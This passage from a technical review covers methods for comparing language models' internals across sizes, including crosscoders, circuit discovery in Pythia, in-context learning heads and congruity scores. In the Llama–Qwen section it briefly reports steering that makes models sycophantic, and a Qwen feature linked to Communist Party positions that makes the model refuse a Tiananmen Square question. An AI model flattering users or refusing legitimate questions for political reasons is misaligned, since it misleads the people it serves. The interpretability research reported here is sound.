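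A test of the features' effects supported the same conclusion. The team added features to the original model's activations, ran the later layers of the chat model on the result, and measured how much the output probabilities differed from the chat model's. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms. For the opening tokens of a response, adding the top half of these reduced the difference by 50%, and adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with higher relative norms did no better than those with lower ones, though the features selected by latent scaling did.

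Latent scaling has to be modified for models of different sizes, because the large model's decoder vector has more entries than the small model's activations h^A, so the two can't be compared directly. One option is to fit a new vector v in the small model's space by minimising Σ ‖f_j v − h^A‖², then check how much of h^A it explains. The result could be compared with those for features known to be shared, which is also how Minder and colleagues calibrated their ratios.

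### How crosscoders miss exclusive features

Limiting the number of active features creates the opposite bias. Minder and colleagues describe a shared feature that reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. The shared feature reduces the total loss by 1.2, so it takes the place of the exclusive feature, even though the exclusive feature matters more to its own model. When they let each model choose its active features separately, the crosscoder found more chat-only features, but latent decoupling increased and no more features passed their check than before.

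The dictionary can also leave out changes, and a researcher who looks only at its features would miss them. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all the crosscoder's features together.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried to counter the bias towards shared features with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. Before training, they divided the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A's features have no connection to B, so using them for concepts that both models share can't reduce B's reconstruction loss. In the main version, each model has 6,554 of the 131,072 features (5%) to itself, and the remaining 90% are shared.

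They first tested the design on artificial activations whose underlying concepts were known. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with 51 exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Model A's activations were sums of a few active concepts. Model B's were built the same way, but after a random affine map had changed all the directions, to simulate the two models encoding the concepts differently. They counted a concept as recovered if a feature's cosine similarity with it was above 0.8.

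The dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which the researchers consider the most realistic case. All the crosscoders they tested learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the dedicated version. A crosscoder trained too briefly could therefore miss a change.

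The drawback was a higher rate of false positives. Some features in the exclusive parts matched shared concepts, while others matched nothing. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is worth accepting when screening a model for dangerous differences, because later checks can remove false positives but can't recover a difference that the crosscoder missed. The dedicated version is less suited to deciding whether a mechanism changed with size. It always has 6,554 places for features exclusive to each model, even if the models have no differences, so the number of exclusive features can't measure how much has changed.

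### Comparing Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared two real models of about the same size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which is from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nobody knows which features are truly exclusive to either, so they devised an exclusivity score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder:

1. Train an affine map between the two models' activations.
2. Use it to convert a feature's decoder vector from one model to the other.
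3. Steer each model with its own version of the vector at increasing strengths.
4. Have an AI judge rate how similar the changes in behaviour are, from 1 to 5.
5. Subtract the rating from 6, so that a score of 5 means the feature's effect did not transfer.

They scored only features that had a recognisable effect in their own model. Among the supposedly exclusive features, the dedicated crosscoder had more scores of 5 and fewer near 1 than the standard one. The standard crosscoder had no fully exclusive features, and the 500 most weighted towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

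Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features labelled exclusive did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, but some corresponded to clear differences. A feature in Qwen controlled agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers steered against it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer to a question about Tiananmen Square that it otherwise refused. A feature in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. The Qwen feature appeared with all three seeds they tried, but the Llama feature appeared with only two.

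A high exclusivity score can also be a false positive. One of the highest-scoring features made Llama generate text about floating islands, while the converted vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen very likely can represent floating islands. The affine map may have been inaccurate for this feature, or Qwen may represent the concept in a way the map can't capture. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that a model-exclusive feature is exclusive only as a representation, and that the other model may have the same concept in another form.

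This matters even more when one model is small and the other is large, since the maps Chen and colleagues trained from small to large models lost up to 39%. A small model may also respond incoherently to steering because it is less capable, and the judge could mistake this for a difference in the feature.

Llama and Qwen differ in training data and design, so their exclusive features are not evidence about the effect of size. A test of size would need crosscoders for mixed pairs and for the seed baseline at both sizes, which would take a lot of compute. For two 8-billion-parameter models, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three high-end graphics cards to collect the activations and another day on one card to train each crosscoder. Starting with Pythia's smaller models would take less compute.

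### A shared feature can hide a changed mechanism

Even a perfect crosscoder can miss a changed mechanism, because a shared feature shows at most that both models represent the same quantity. The models may still compute or use it differently.

Only some of the state-tracking models from Li and colleagues compute parity in the early layers. A crosscoder trained on the last layers of one model of each kind could learn a shared parity feature, making their mechanisms appear to match. At an early layer, the same feature should be exclusive to the model that computes parity early. Researchers therefore need to train crosscoders at several depths, although each additional layer increases the compute required.

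A difference in use can also stay hidden, as in the earlier example of two networks that share their colour and shape features but read out different ones. A crosscoder can miss the difference even if the first network represents only colour and the second only shape. If colour and shape always agree in the training images, a feature that follows one also follows the other. The crosscoder can give this feature a decoder vector in each network and reconstruct both networks' activations perfectly, with a relative norm of 0.5. Pairing features by correlation, as Lan and colleagues do, has the same weakness. As with stitching, the remedy is to include inputs where colour and shape disagree.

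Steering provides some evidence about whether models use their shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared features closest to it, and combined those features' decoder vectors in Qwen. The result made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way, which suggests that the later layers of both models respond similarly to this combination of features. But steering adds a vector to the model, often at high strength, so it doesn't show that either model relies on these features when it gives sycophantic answers without steering. To test that, researchers would remove a shared feature from both models during the task and check whether the same answers change.

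An exclusive feature needs the same test before it counts as evidence of a changed mechanism. A large model may have a feature for medieval law that a small one lacks, while both add numbers in the same way. If removing a feature doesn't change the large model's answers on a task, the task probably doesn't depend on that feature, although another part of the model may be compensating for its loss.

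## Comparing circuits across model sizes

A circuit contains only the parts of a model that a task needs, whereas a feature dictionary can include features the task doesn't use. Researchers can find the task's circuit in a small model and in a large one, then compare what the parts do.

### How researchers find a circuit

The best-known example is the indirect object task. A model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers score the model by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

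Researchers also need a corrupted prompt with the same form but a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. They run the model on both prompts and record the activations. Then they run the clean prompt again, but replace what one component sends to another with the activation from the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference falls, that connection carries information about which name is repeated.

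These connections are called edges. Each links the output of one attention head or MLP to the input of a later one. Pythia-410M has 80,581 edges, so testing them one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every effect at once from gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to a small change at each component's input. For an edge from u to v,

score ≈ (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the loss at v's input).

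This estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, which is often wrong for a change as large as swapping a name. A variant called EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores, corrupt all the others, and check how much of the model's performance survives. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, use a common definition of this faithfulness:

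f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the score on the task for the circuit C, the whole model M, or the model with everything corrupted (∅). Suppose the whole model has a logit difference of 3 and the fully corrupted one has −3. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.8 then has a faithfulness of 0.8, although it keeps only 60% of the original logit difference. Two studies that both require "80%" can therefore accept different circuits.

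Researchers use path patching to find out what the components do, which the list of edges doesn't show. They change one head's output, hold the other heads at their clean activations, and let the change reach only a chosen set of later components. This can show, for example, that one head supplies the information that determines where another attends.

### The same roles in larger Pythia models

The main evidence that circuits carry over between sizes comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout training, on four tasks:

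- the indirect object task;
- choosing "he" or "she" to refer to a named person;
- completing a sentence about a war with an end year later than its start year;
- making a verb agree with its subject.

At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, among circuits with up to 5% of its edges.

They analysed the indirect object circuit most closely. In the fully trained models, it works in three steps:

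1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that a name has appeared before. Duplicate-token heads attend to the earlier copy of the current token, and induction heads attend to the token that followed it.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to make later heads attend less to the repeated name. (The S stands for the sentence's subject, John.)
3. Name-mover heads attend to the other name and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name.

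For each step, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the total effect came from heads with the expected role. For the last step, for example, they divided the effect of the name-mover and copy-suppression heads on the logit difference by the effect of all heads. In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they stayed stable after the circuit formed. The 70M model never learned the task, so the team left it out of this analysis.

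Larger models used more components, but mostly because more heads played the same role, which is consistent with a rescaled mechanism. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for both indirect objects and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the result for the year task is significant on its own.

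Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. Whether this counts as a changed mechanism depends on the level of description. All the models detect which name is repeated, but the larger ones have an additional way to do it. A prediction about the S-inhibition heads based on the 160M model should therefore hold for the larger models, but a list of the heads that detect repetition in the 160M model would omit the larger models' duplicate-token heads.

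If heads with known roles account for 60% of a step, a larger model could also be doing something new in the other 40% that this comparison would not detect. The criterion for assigning heads a known role was especially loose in the first step, since a head only needed an above-average induction or duplicate-token score.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and all but the smallest models performed about equally well. This matching behaviour helps when comparing mechanisms, but choosing tasks this way also favours those with a simple solution, which a larger model would gain little from replacing. The team warns that harder tasks may allow more algorithms and show a different pattern.

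### Why counting shared heads raises a false alarm

Heads can change roles even within one model as it trains. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a series such as the days of the week, lost that role to another head. Someone who counted the heads shared between checkpoints would report a change of mechanism, even though comparing roles would show that the model still had name-movers in different heads.

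Counting shared heads makes even less sense between models of different sizes, because heads with the same label, such as head 6 of layer 4 in Pythia-160M and in Pythia-2.8B, have nothing else in common.

The search for circuits itself adds noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured this on a copying task, in which a model sees five random words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The team used ACDC, a method that removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. They repeated the search with new words and compared the circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

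| Model | Attention heads | Possible edges | Share kept | Edges kept (approx.) | Overlap between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 0.795 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.589 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 0.446 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 0.478 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 0.385 |

An overlap of 0.385 means that two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges. Both searches used the same model and task, so the mismatch in the remaining edges comes from the search and the sample of words. This noise is greater in the larger models, so here too each size needs its own baseline.

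The number of edges in a circuit follows the model's number of heads more closely than its number of parameters. Pythia-1B has far more parameters than Pythia-160M but fewer heads, and its circuit is smaller. Circuit size is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a mechanism is.

The team also searched for separate circuits for common and rare words, and found that they did the same job despite some differences in their edges. These circuits overlapped slightly less than those from repeat searches on words of similar frequency. To test whether this meant that the model copies rare words differently, the team took the edges found only in the circuit for one frequency range and added them to the edges shared by all the circuits. On words from the other ranges, the added edges gave 81% to 97% of the benefit they gave on words from their own range.

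The team tested whether the same procedure can find a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the procedure detected differences in both the structure and the function of their circuits.

A single task can sometimes need more than one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, such as indirect object sentences with three people instead of two. In all three models tested, some pairs of indirect object variants had circuits that each failed on the other variant's prompts. The arithmetic variants had no such pairs. The median overlap between circuits was 0.45 where neither worked on the other's prompts and 0.54 where both did. That gap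 is small given how much repeated searches differ in Pythia, although the two studies calculated overlap differently. Testing whether a circuit still works on the other variant's prompts is much more informative than measuring overlap.

A circuit from a small model can't be run inside a large one, so comparisons between sizes have to rely on the roles that components play. But this can miss differences in how those components work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which the same name-mover head carried different internal signals for different sentence templates. Two models can therefore both have name-movers that select the name using different signals.

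### A claimed phase transition in factual recall

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, May 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a much sharper change with size. It compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, each attention head has its own keys and values, which determine which tokens match and what information they pass on. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

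Venkatesh removed attention heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task. The three tasks were identifying indirect objects, copying repeated random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. It generally took far fewer removals in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Venkatesh also reports a phase transition in factual recall between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in which the circuit collapses to a single bottleneck in layer 0, the first layer.

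The evidence for the bottleneck is that disabling attention in layer 0 reduced accuracy on facts by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model, but by only 36.4% in the 0.5B model. The models do differ, but the difference may have little to do with facts, because every later layer builds on the output of layer 0 and damage there can disrupt almost anything the model does. Venkatesh also replaced the missing values with zeros, which gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

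The results for indirect objects support this suspicion. In the 1.5B model, head 6 of layer 0 was the most important head for both the fact task and the indirect-object task. In the 7B model, the two tasks had different top heads, but these belonged to the same group and shared keys and values. A component that matters most for two different tasks probably does something general, such as combining neighbouring tokens into words.

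The control for the indirect object task removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. In the factual recall test, removing heads from other layers of the 1.5B model did no damage either. These controls show that removing just any head doesn't break the model, but removing the particular heads under study still might. A better test would remove the same group of heads and measure the loss on ordinary text, then remove the other group in layer 0 for comparison. If the loss on ordinary text also rose sharply, the result would be weak evidence about factual recall.

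The figures for the 0.5B model also conflict. Venkatesh states once that breaking its factual recall takes eight removals, but gives the number as one elsewhere in the text and in the results table. If it is one, all three Qwen2.5 models have the same count, and the only transition is a move from layer 4 to layer 0. Another result makes eight more likely. Removing all the heads in layers 0 and 4 left the model with 12.7% accuracy. Its original accuracy was 54% (267 of 493 facts), so if both percentages refer to the full set, it lost about 77% of its accuracy. It would be strange if removing one head in layer 4 did more damage than removing every head in both layers.

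Even if the correct number is eight, one model below the supposed transition and two above it are too few to show whether the change is abrupt. With only one training run at each size, the difference could also be due to chance.

Comparing Qwen2.5 with Pythia is also difficult because removing a group's shared values in Qwen2.5 disables six or seven heads at once, while each removal in Pythia disables one. The indirect object task took two to five removals in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5, so Qwen2.5 may not have lost fewer heads. The gap for factual recall is too large to explain this way, but the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer, training method and the format of the factual prompts. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

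The Pythia results show that the choice of prompts matters a lot. Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on the facts it recalled correctly, and then on the 84 facts that all three recalled correctly.

| Model | Facts known | Removals needed, own facts | Removals needed, shared facts | Shared-fact removals as a share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 135 | 135 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 36 | 50 | 13% |
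| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 4 | 93 | 9% |

When each model is tested on the facts it knows, recall seems to concentrate in fewer heads as the models grow, with the count falling from 135 to 4, but on the shared facts the count falls and then rises again. The larger models' lists include many harder facts that the smallest model doesn't know, so the first comparison changes difficulty along with size. The steady fall comes from the choice of prompts, and a researcher who saw only those counts could mistake it for a change of mechanism. The 160M model's count is also weak evidence of a circuit, since it includes nearly every head in the model.

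### Syllogisms, and a much larger model

In other cases, the small model can't do the task. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C". Early on, some heads make B more likely because it followed "A are" in the first sentence. Head 10 of layer 11 then uses the information that B appears twice to lower B's logit, and later heads move C to the final position.

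They looked for the same pattern in other models and found erratic activations in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, but a compatible pattern in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. This is a difference in ability, not a changed mechanism behind the same answers, because the models' outputs don't match. Pythia-70M got only 19% of the symbolic syllogisms right and Pythia-160M got 0%, compared with 99% for Pythia-410M. An answer counts as right if the model prefers C to B, so guessing would give 50%. Pythia-160M always preferred B, as a model would if it repeated the first sentence and never suppressed B.

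Pythia-1B had the compatible pattern but got only 30% right, so having similar components doesn't guarantee that they work well enough to produce the answer.

Both Qwen2.5 models tested, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, suppress B at the last token instead of at the position of C in the second sentence. The difference therefore seems to come from the model family, not size. Within the GPT-2 family, the suppression pattern was similar from the smallest model to the largest, but more heads contributed in complicated ways as size increased. Kim and colleagues suspect that world knowledge interferes more in larger models. GPT-2 XL did worse than smaller models on syllogisms with letters and better on those with real words, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

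Most circuit research uses models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. An early exception was a 2023 study in which Lieberum and colleagues examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions. According to Venkatesh, the standard techniques still worked at that size, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented. Shao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that mechanisms persist across models, but it more directly shows that circuit analysis is possible in a large model. It doesn't establish whether a small model would have the same circuit.

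### Which heads carry in-context learning

In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is a stronger candidate for a mechanism that changes with size. Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head as its source. Induction heads find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came next. Function-vector heads produce a vector that represents the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this vector to the activations on another prompt can make the model do the task even when that prompt has no useful examples.

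Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed heads of each type by replacing their outputs with their averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Some heads score highly as both types, so Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

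In the 70M model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally. As models grew, removing function-vector heads did more and more damage relative to removing induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. An explanation of in-context learning based on induction heads in a small model would therefore be misleading for a large one.

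This is the best evidence among these studies that scale changes which operation models rely on, but the result for the smallest models is uncertain. Pythia-70M has 48 heads, so sparing the top 2% means sparing a single head, which hardly separates the two kinds. Its function-vector scores were also very low. If the model already does badly on many of the tasks, removing either kind of head can't lower its accuracy much. Across all 12 models, the function-vector scores had no clear trend with size, unlike the effects of removing the heads.

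The result also depends on how researchers define in-context learning. Some earlier studies measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. Two researchers using different definitions could compare the same two models and reach opposite conclusions about which heads matter.

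Training time further complicates the comparison. In Pythia, induction heads appear around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change role during training, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. A large model early in training could therefore rely on induction as a small one does, even if the finished models differ.

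The shift towards function-vector heads may not hold for every way of making a model bigger. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that gain depth during training by copying existing layers, and models that run the same layers several times. Both relied more on induction heads than ordinary models did. In the grown models, most of the strongest induction heads were copies of early ones that had then trained further.

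### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

If circuits carry over, a small model's circuit should help find the large model's. Shao and colleagues tested this with a matrix W that converts s, the importance scores for the small model's heads and MLPs, into sW, the scores for the large model's. The higher a component's score, the closer its activation stays to the clean value rather than the corrupted one. They trained W so that the large model's output stayed close to normal while as few components as possible kept their clean activations.

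They then measured faithfulness across circuits of many sizes. Circuits moved from Llama-3 1B to 3B scored an average of 0.44 on tasks left out of W's training. Random matrices gave 0.25, and scoring the large model's components directly gave 0.38. Results were worse for larger gaps in size and much worse for Qwen2.5.

The improvement over the direct method partly reflects how weak that method was, which scored 0.28 on the indirect object task, barely above random. W is also trained on the large model's own outputs, so it can learn which of that model's components are generally useful, much as a stitching map can learn the task. When the small model's scores were scrambled to test for this, the result fell only from 0.31 to 0.28 on the indirect object task, but from 0.49 to 0.25 on subtraction. The small model's circuit clearly contributed something on subtraction, but there is little evidence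 that it did on indirect objects. Even where the prediction works, it shows which components matter, not whether they do the same thing in both models.

### Backup heads and other sources of error

Removing a head can make other heads contribute more, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. Suppose a name-mover adds 2 to the logit difference, and backup heads add 1.5 when it is removed. Removing the name-mover then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. If a large model has more backups than a small one, each of its heads will look less important even if the heads have the same roles in both models, and this could be mistaken for a change of mechanism. Path patching reduces the problem because it holds the other heads fixed, so they can't compensate. Removing all the heads with the same role together also helps.

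A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on what replaces the activations outside it. Researchers can use zeros, an average, or activations from a corrupted prompt. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits from models above 70 million parameters kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy with activations from a corrupted prompt. With zeros, the same circuits' accuracy fell to near chance in the larger models. Using different replacements for the small and large models could therefore create a false difference between them.

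Circuit size also depends on the threshold. Moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, but barely changed how well their edges transferred between common and rare words. Researchers who find more components in larger models should therefore check that the result holds at several thresholds.

The search method also affects circuit size. When the team limited EAP-IG to as many edges as ACDC used, its circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of models above 160 million parameters, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Tigges and colleagues avoided inaccurate circuits by requiring 80% of the original performance, but EAP-IG may have included many unnecessary edges to reach that threshold. If it includes more unnecessary edges in larger models, some of the growth in circuit size they found comes from the method.

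A high faithfulness score can be misleading. An average of 80% can mean that the circuit works moderately well on every prompt, or perfectly on four out of five and not at all on the rest. Many studies also test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The circuits of a small and a large model can therefore both pass such a test even if neither explains its model well.

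The hardest problem is non-identifiability, which means that more than one circuit can fit the evidence. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits in their tiny XOR network, and the number of valid explanations grew quickly as they made their networks larger. The repeated searches in Pythia suggest that the problem persists in language models. Finding different circuits in a small and a large model is therefore weak evidence of a changed mechanism, since each model may also contain the circuit found in the other. Researchers can search each model several times and keep the edges that appear in most of its circuits before they compare roles. They can also look for the small model's algorithm in the large model. If they find it, the difference between the original circuits is no longer evidence that the mechanism changed, though the large model may still support other explanations.

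## Testing whether two models share an algorithm without naming it

To compare two circuits, researchers have to work out what the components do in both models. Sun and Toneva propose a test that avoids this work. It tests for interpretive equivalence, their term for two models sharing an algorithm. Other methods swap activations between networks and check whether the outputs change as they would if the networks shared an algorithm.

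### The congruity score

Sun and Toneva's principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Comparing whole sets of networks instead of single circuits avoids the problem that one circuit can fit several algorithms.

Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, but new ones are easy to make. Altering a component that a task doesn't use leaves the algorithm for that task unchanged, so each alteration gives another implementation. For models A and B, one round of the test has three steps:

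1. Make a variant of A by altering components outside its circuit, and a variant of B in the same way.
2. Run the same inputs through all four networks and measure the distances between their activations. The distance is the error that remains after the best linear map from one network's activations to the other's, in whichever direction is worse. The map may rotate or shrink the activations but not enlarge them.
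3. Add 1 to a running total s if A is at least as close to its own variant as to B. Add another 1 if B is at least as close to its own variant as to A.

After n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If A and B are indistinguishable, A is closer to its variant than to B about half the time, and likewise for B. About half of the 2n comparisons then add 1 to s, so s is close to n and congruity is close to 1. If the models are fully separable, every comparison adds 1, so s is 2n and congruity is 0. The table gives some cases for n = 100.

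| Rounds in which A is closer to its own variant | Rounds in which B is closer to its own variant | s/n | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 75 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row shows a weakness of the formula. Suppose A's variants are nearly identical, while each of B's variants lies at distance 1 from them, in directions perpendicular to one another. Any two of B's variants are then about 1.41 apart, so each is closer to A's variants than to B's other variants. The two sets are easy to tell apart, yet congruity is 1. This could happen when B is much larger than A, because a large model has more unused components to alter, so its variants may differ more. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal the problem.

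The score also needs many rounds, because chance moves s away from n even when the models are indistinguishable, and a move in either direction lowers the score. If the comparisons are independent, the expected congruity of two indistinguishable models is about 0.82 with 10 rounds and 0.94 with 100.

### Six ways to detect a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tried the score on their hand-written permutation detectors, which check that a list contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two algorithms look for duplicates, one of them after replacing each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list.

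They converted each algorithm into a transformer and, for each one, trained 100 more transformers to follow the same steps internally. These had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy is little help in telling which algorithm a model uses.

Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and low between networks with different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. Sun and Toneva suggest that the score could therefore also measure how much two algorithms differ. However, the 0.43 appears to include each sorting algorithm's comparison with itself. If those four comparisons scored close to 1, the average between different sorting algorithms was only about 0.24.

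The result is encouraging for comparisons between sizes, because the score detected a shared algorithm even in networks of very different widths. A similarity score computed on single pairs of networks would have been affected by the same variation, with no variants to show how much of it is normal.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

The test on real language models used the indirect object task and models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier circuit studies had found one circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one across Pythia's sizes. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads produce when the two names trade places. They then measured distances on 200 sentences.

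Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-2.8B is equivalent to Pythia-160M on this task, so analysing the smaller model would be enough.

That conclusion is plausible, since Tigges and colleagues found similar roles at both sizes, but the scores support it less than they seem to. The Pythia models share their training text, tokenizer and design, and GPT-2 differs from them in all three. Any of these could make activations more alike within a family than between families, regardless of algorithm. Separating the explanations would require two models from one family with different algorithms, or two from different families with the same one. Li and colleagues' state-tracking copies of Pythia-160M would provide the first kind of pair.

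Two pairs from different families also had unexpectedly high scores: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name-mover heads may be responsible. But if Pythia-160M shares an algorithm with GPT-2 medium and with the other Pythia models, GPT-2 medium should match those models too, and it didn't. So if a high score is taken to mean that two models share an algorithm, at least some of these scores must be misleading.

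The way the variants were made raises another doubt. Two networks with the same algorithm could differ in every weight in the permutation test, but a language-model variant was the original network with some heads' outputs replaced, so it would normally stay close to the original. A separately trained model should be further from the original even if it uses the same algorithm, which would push congruity towards 0 and cause a false alarm. High scores within a family are therefore surprising, and the permutation test can't explain them because its variants were made differently.

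One possible explanation is that the distances were too coarse. Sun and Toneva define a model's representation as the activations of all its layers joined together, which for GPT-2 small means 9,216 numbers per sentence. As with CCA, that is enough for an unrestricted linear map to fit 200 sentences perfectly. The rule against enlarging activations limits this, but it also makes models look far apart when their activations differ in scale. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, no permitted map can reproduce more than a tenth of their size. Researchers should rescale the activations first, measure the distance on sentences not used to fit the map, and measure the seed baseline for congruity.

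Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token of ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 in their control, which included every kind of token. This is higher than the average for the sorting algorithms, so a score near 0.5 has no fixed meaning across experiments.

The test needs some knowledge of the circuits, because researchers must know which components they can safely alter. Sun and Toneva point out that finding individually unimportant components is much easier than finding a minimal circuit. But backup heads can look unimportant one at a time and still matter when several change together, so researchers should check that each variant still does the task. The choice of alterations also sets the level of description, because it determines which networks count as implementations of the same algorithm.

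### What the theory guarantees

Sun and Toneva prove that interpretations and representations constrain each other. To measure the distance between two interpretations, they match each implementation of either one with the closest implementation of the other, then take the largest gap. An interpretation's interpretive compression is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations.

One result guarantees that two models with similar outputs and similar representations also have close interpretations, provided that compression is low. The guarantee is weak when compression is high. For example, if each interpretation has implementations up to 5 units apart, the upper bound on the distance between the interpretations is at least 10 units, even when the two models' representations match perfectly. High compression is likely when a large model has many components that the task doesn't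 use.

Conversely, if two interpretations are close, the models' representations can't differ much. This result also has an exception, when a small change in a circuit can cause a large change in the representation.

A third result is that the comparisons that make up congruity will usually separate two different interpretations, unless implementations of the same interpretation are far apart or implementations of different interpretations happen to have similar representations. The theorem doesn't establish how often either exception occurs in trained models, and its terms depend on the full set of implementations, which researchers can only sample.

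### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Researchers can test more directly whether two networks share an algorithm by changing a network's activations. Suppose an algorithm takes a left pair and a right pair of letters and outputs "yes" if the letters match in both pairs or in neither. It first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

For the letters A A B C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". For D E F F, only the right pair matches, so the answer is also "no". If we run the algorithm on A A B C but replace its result for the left pair with the one from D E F F, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer becomes "yes".

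The interchange interventions that He, Wu and colleagues used do the same to a network. Researchers would copy the activations that supposedly hold the left pair's result from the second run into the first, then check whether the network answers "yes". That answer would be informative because neither input produces it alone. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

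An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map links the network's activations to the algorithm's quantities so that interventions on either have matching effects. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching effects alone don't establish where the network represents each quantity. Establishing that also requires each quantity to have a separate part of the network.

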